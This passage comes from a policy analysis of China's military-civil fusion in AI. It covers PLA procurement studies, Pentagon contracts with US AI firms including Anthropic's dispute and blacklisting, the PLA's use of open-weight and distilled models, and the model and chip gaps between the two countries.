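In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding gives a broader reason to care about these channels. He argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, are those that spread it most widely, and that inventing it first matters less. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but on Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine-based manufacturing through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to do it.

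If AI is like that, an army with a decent model in every headquarters and repair depot may gain more than an army with a brilliant model in a single laboratory. A country's rank in AI research would then be a poor guide to its military strength, and the links between civilian and military work would matter a great deal. That would put China at a disadvantage if Ding's measure is still roughly right.

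Ding's argument is open to two objections. The first is that his cases unfolded over decades, whereas a war over Taiwan could come much sooner. The second is that some uses of AI don't need to spread far, because a few excellent systems for finding ships could matter more than widespread use of chatbots.

### American AI companies and the Pentagon in 2026

Ding's figures don't capture how quickly the Pentagon has taken up commercial AI since July 2025, when it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. In about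 a year, this spin-on effort turned the prototypes into the basis of tools now in use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle reports that the Pentagon also sought a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline users' requests.

The consequences of Anthropic's refusal are the best available test of whether American companies' freedom to say no gives China an edge. The company would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour dealt with only one of the designations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of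 Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation.

Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. Whatever the court decides, an American AI company can refuse its armed forces' demands and argue about them in public, but doing so may be very expensive. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

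Meanwhile, the armed forces bought from Anthropic's competitors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, as saying in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved. Work on Maven, the Palantir system that American forces use to analyse battlefield data, had moved months before. Michael added that soldiers preferred the replacements, though he had reason to say so during a lawsuit. He also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon delay and trouble but did not cut the armed forces off from advanced AI, because other companies were willing to sell it. The outcome might be different if every leading American laboratory refused the same use.

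Ordinary staff also have access. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Around the end of August, the platform added versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). This is an impressive start by Ding's standard, though the number of users doesn't measure how they use it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox.

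## What PLA purchases show about civilian AI in military use

The PLA posts some of its requests for proposals online, and later posts notices naming the winners. These records are among the best ways for outsiders to see which Chinese companies sell AI to the armed forces, and CSET researchers have published three large studies of them.

Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy wrote the earliest of these studies for CSET in 2021. They searched more than 66,000 records that PLA units and defence state-owned enterprises had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. AI made up about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. The PLA seemed most interested in using it to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need repair, conduct information warfare, and help unmanned vehicles navigate and recognize targets.

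US sanctions and export controls named only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers, most of which were private technology companies founded after 2010. Some suppliers made a business of reselling foreign components or data to PLA units and sanctioned defence firms. The three authors warned that advanced American chips could reach the PLA through such gaps in US controls.

Fedasiuk's 2021 study concluded that fusion was helping the PLA acquire commercial technology, and that many private suppliers had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly. This evidence doesn't show how many of them would have sold to the PLA without state help. The study also estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military.

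### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers a larger set of contracts, drawn from 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou identified the notices using keyword searches and language models. Their definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as drones and image recognition.

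At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into three groups. They called a company a nontraditional vendor if it reported no state ownership.

| | State-owned enterprises | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat winners | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 764 | 423 |
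| Total value, where published | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Average value | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |
| Success rate in recorded bids | 63% | 61% | 61% |

(The 40 is what remains of the 338 after subtracting the other two groups, and the 410 follows from the published averages.)

Both sides of the fusion debate can find support in the purchase records. Nontraditional vendors were nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners and won the most contracts. Defense One (2025) presented the study as a warning about small companies, and raised the possibility that an untrained fishing boat crew could use drones and software from one of them, JOUAV, to pick out ships at night. JOUAV won 12 contracts, mostly for drones, but the fishing boat scenario is not in the records.

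A skeptic can reply that state-owned enterprises took more than twice as much money as nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was over four times as large. Eleven of the top 15 winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, the electronics conglomerate, won 90 contracts, the most of any state firm, while only one nontraditional vendor won at least 20.

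The number of contracts is a better guide than their value to how widely the PLA can buy AI, and it weakens the skeptics' case somewhat. Civilian firms were selling to the PLA directly, not just making parts for a state conglomerate. State firms still dominate by contract value, which better reflects who builds the larger systems.

The similar success rates are weaker evidence of open competition than they seem. Each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so lower-ranked bidders are missing. The rates also cover only organizations that had won at least twice. Of the 3,789 bidders in the full set, 2,229 never won. If most of those were small private firms, the true success rate for such firms would be much lower than 61 per cent.

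Some "nontraditional" vendors also have ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the 243 vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden state ties.

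A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial governments invested heavily in it. The company sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. The sale shows that a nontraditional vendor can get equipment into service, but Tengden is a poor example of the army adopting civilian AI, since its founder and much of its money came from the state.

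Civilian universities won contracts too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, ASPI's tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and left out eight. East China Normal University, rated "low", won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Because these projects are applied military work, they are better evidence of the PLA's access to civilian AI than the research rankings are.

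### Why the authors don't credit fusion

The PLA's AI purchases grew. McFaul and colleagues compared May to December in each year because some records from early 2023 are missing. The number of awards rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249 (they print 16 per cent, an arithmetic error), and their value rose 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million.

Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making military-civil fusion a national strategy. But Chinese technology companies were also growing quickly in those years, for reasons that had little to do with the army. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the trend, though they think it may be yielding results. Testing this would require comparable records from before the reforms, or a way to compare firms that benefited from them with similar firms that didn't. The 2020 contracts can't provide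 this comparison because the earlier CSET team collected and counted them differently.

Public notices also omit secret purchases and the private, invitation-only work that a firm may get after doing well in a public tender. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years. On an annual basis, that is about a sixth of the 2021 estimate, a gap that reflects omissions from the public record more than any fall in spending. The state still shields its own conglomerates from competition for major weapons, so the public record probably overstates the importance of small firms in the PLA's overall buying.

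For comparison, the Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies in July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total. That figure is a ceiling, and the Chinese figure covers only part of the PLA's purchases, so we can't conclude that the Pentagon spends more. But the public notices alone give no reason to think that the PLA is outspending it.

### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years and concentrates on intelligence, surveillance, targeting, communications and command. The PLA wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, and to make deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. It also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it sees weaknesses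 in its officer corps.

None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think many were for experiments or prototypes. They also suggest that the PLA describes sensitive projects openly to attract commercial suppliers. That seems plausible, and fusion's planners wanted the PLA to attract such suppliers.

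A request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. With 9,000 requests, the PLA may be adopting AI very quickly, or it may be trying many things that produce nothing useful. Other researchers can't easily check the study's interpretation of the documents, because they are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

Even contract awards should be interpreted with caution, as the case of Shanxi 100 Trust shows. This private IT firm in Taiyuan, with 266 employees, had clearance for classified projects and won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. The company said Xi had reviewed its products three times. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) reports that on 8 February 2026 the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned the firm from all military procurement for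 a year, announcing that it had submitted falsified bidding documents.

Sun thinks the speed that lets small firms beat state conglomerates also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. That may be true, but larger firms have also been penalized for misconduct in bidding. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* describes at least 21 such penalties between 2021 and 2026, many of them against leading cybersecurity companies. The penalties were for the bids, not for faulty products, so 100 Trust's software may have worked well. But they do mean that winning contracts is a poor measure of a supplier's ability.

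### Do open-weight models feed the PLA?

DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alibaba does the same with many of its Qwen models, and Zhipu with its GLM series. In the United States, Meta did so with Llama.

The PLA's interest in these models is well documented. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that the Taipei Times (2025) carried. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes more purchasing records, which two US House committees published in November. Reuters also reported in 2024 that researchers, including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama to answer military questions.

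| Model | User | Purpose | Kind of evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | NORINCO | Self-driving combat-support vehicle, the P60 | Product launch, 2025 | Taipei Times |
| DeepSeek | Xi'an Technological University | Assessing battlefield scenarios | Research result | Sun |
| DeepSeek | PLA | Cyber training range | Tender | IANS |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | PLA | Servers for a command system | Tender, 2026 | IANS |
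| GLM | PLA | Office network | Tender, 2024 | IANS |
| Llama | Researchers, some from the PLA | Military question-answering | Paper, 2024 | Reuters |

None of these is clearly a fielded system. NORINCO's vehicle comes closest, but its public showing doesn't establish that the PLA has equipped a brigade with it. The Xi'an researchers reported that their system assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours, but these figures don't measure the quality of the assessments. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

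The PLA's use of these models may have little to do with fusion, because anyone can download them. The PLA doesn't need Alibaba's help to run Qwen, so a tender that names Qwen is compatible with the company's denial that it works for the armed forces. Meta certainly wasn't taking part in a Chinese industrial strategy when it released Llama. The committees also cite public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

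PLA researchers have even learned from American models that are not open. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, covers more than 80 papers and patents, many of which involve distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of military software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. This is again a paper and not proof of a system in service, but the work did not require any Chinese AI company to share anything with the PLA.

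Sun makes a good counterargument that once a model is free, the advantage goes to whoever can most quickly install it on a closed network, get it running on the available chips, tune it on military material and fix it when it breaks. Sun cites a Jamestown Foundation analysis of hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, which found that private companies won most of the contracts.

DataExa, a private company in Xiamen, has built a language model for military use and in March 2026 launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous AI agent OpenClaw. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* lists the PLA Army and the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm among DataExa's customers.

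The PLA may also be in contact with the companies that make the models. According to IANS, the House committees found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu's engineers were helping the unit adapt GLM, that would be much stronger evidence for fusion than a download of the model.

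The PLA needs willing firms and seems to have them. But most of the firms we can see are small contractors paid to install and adapt other people's models, and armies everywhere hire contractors. Military-civil fusion may have made these firms easier to hire, for example by simplifying licences, though nobody has shown how much difference it made. Open-weight models reduce the PLA's dependence on fusion.

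The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing these models, foreign armed forces couldn't download them, and the PLA could get them only with the laboratories' cooperation.

### How far behind are the models and chips?

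Chinese models trail the American frontier by months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, and in cyber operations to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026.

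The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that, by September, Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that nobody should assume the United States still has a safe six-month lead in cyber. They are right to worry, though their example implies a lag of about five months. American developers also hold some models back, so comparing released models can understate their lead.

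CNAS (2026) argues that what Chinese systems can do matters more than how far behind they are, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. That is surely the right priority for someone defending a power grid, because a model five months behind can still find a way in. But the finding doesn't settle whether China has an advantage, because the United States has such models too.

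For most soldiers, the lag between the best model and the one they use may matter more than the lag between countries. The researchers in Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, in their 2025 paper. American officials have also complained about government systems, as noted earlier.

The gap in chips is harder to express in months. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking advanced US-designed chips, which suggests that it didn't regard Chinese ones as a full substitute. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (April 2026), from the House Select Committee on China, described both legal and illegal Chinese efforts to obtain the technology. Military suppliers have turned to Huawei's processors as Nvidia's have become harder to buy. Sun argues that this makes private firms more dependent on the state and more eager to prove their loyalty through military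 work. If so, American export controls are helping to advance military-civil fusion, but the evidence is limited because Sun's main example is a single company, 100 Trust.

A chip shortage hurts firms that want to train large models or run them for many users the most. It matters less for a small model on a drone. In a 2024 paper that AsiaOne describes, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model enough to run on a drone, so that the drone could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operators.
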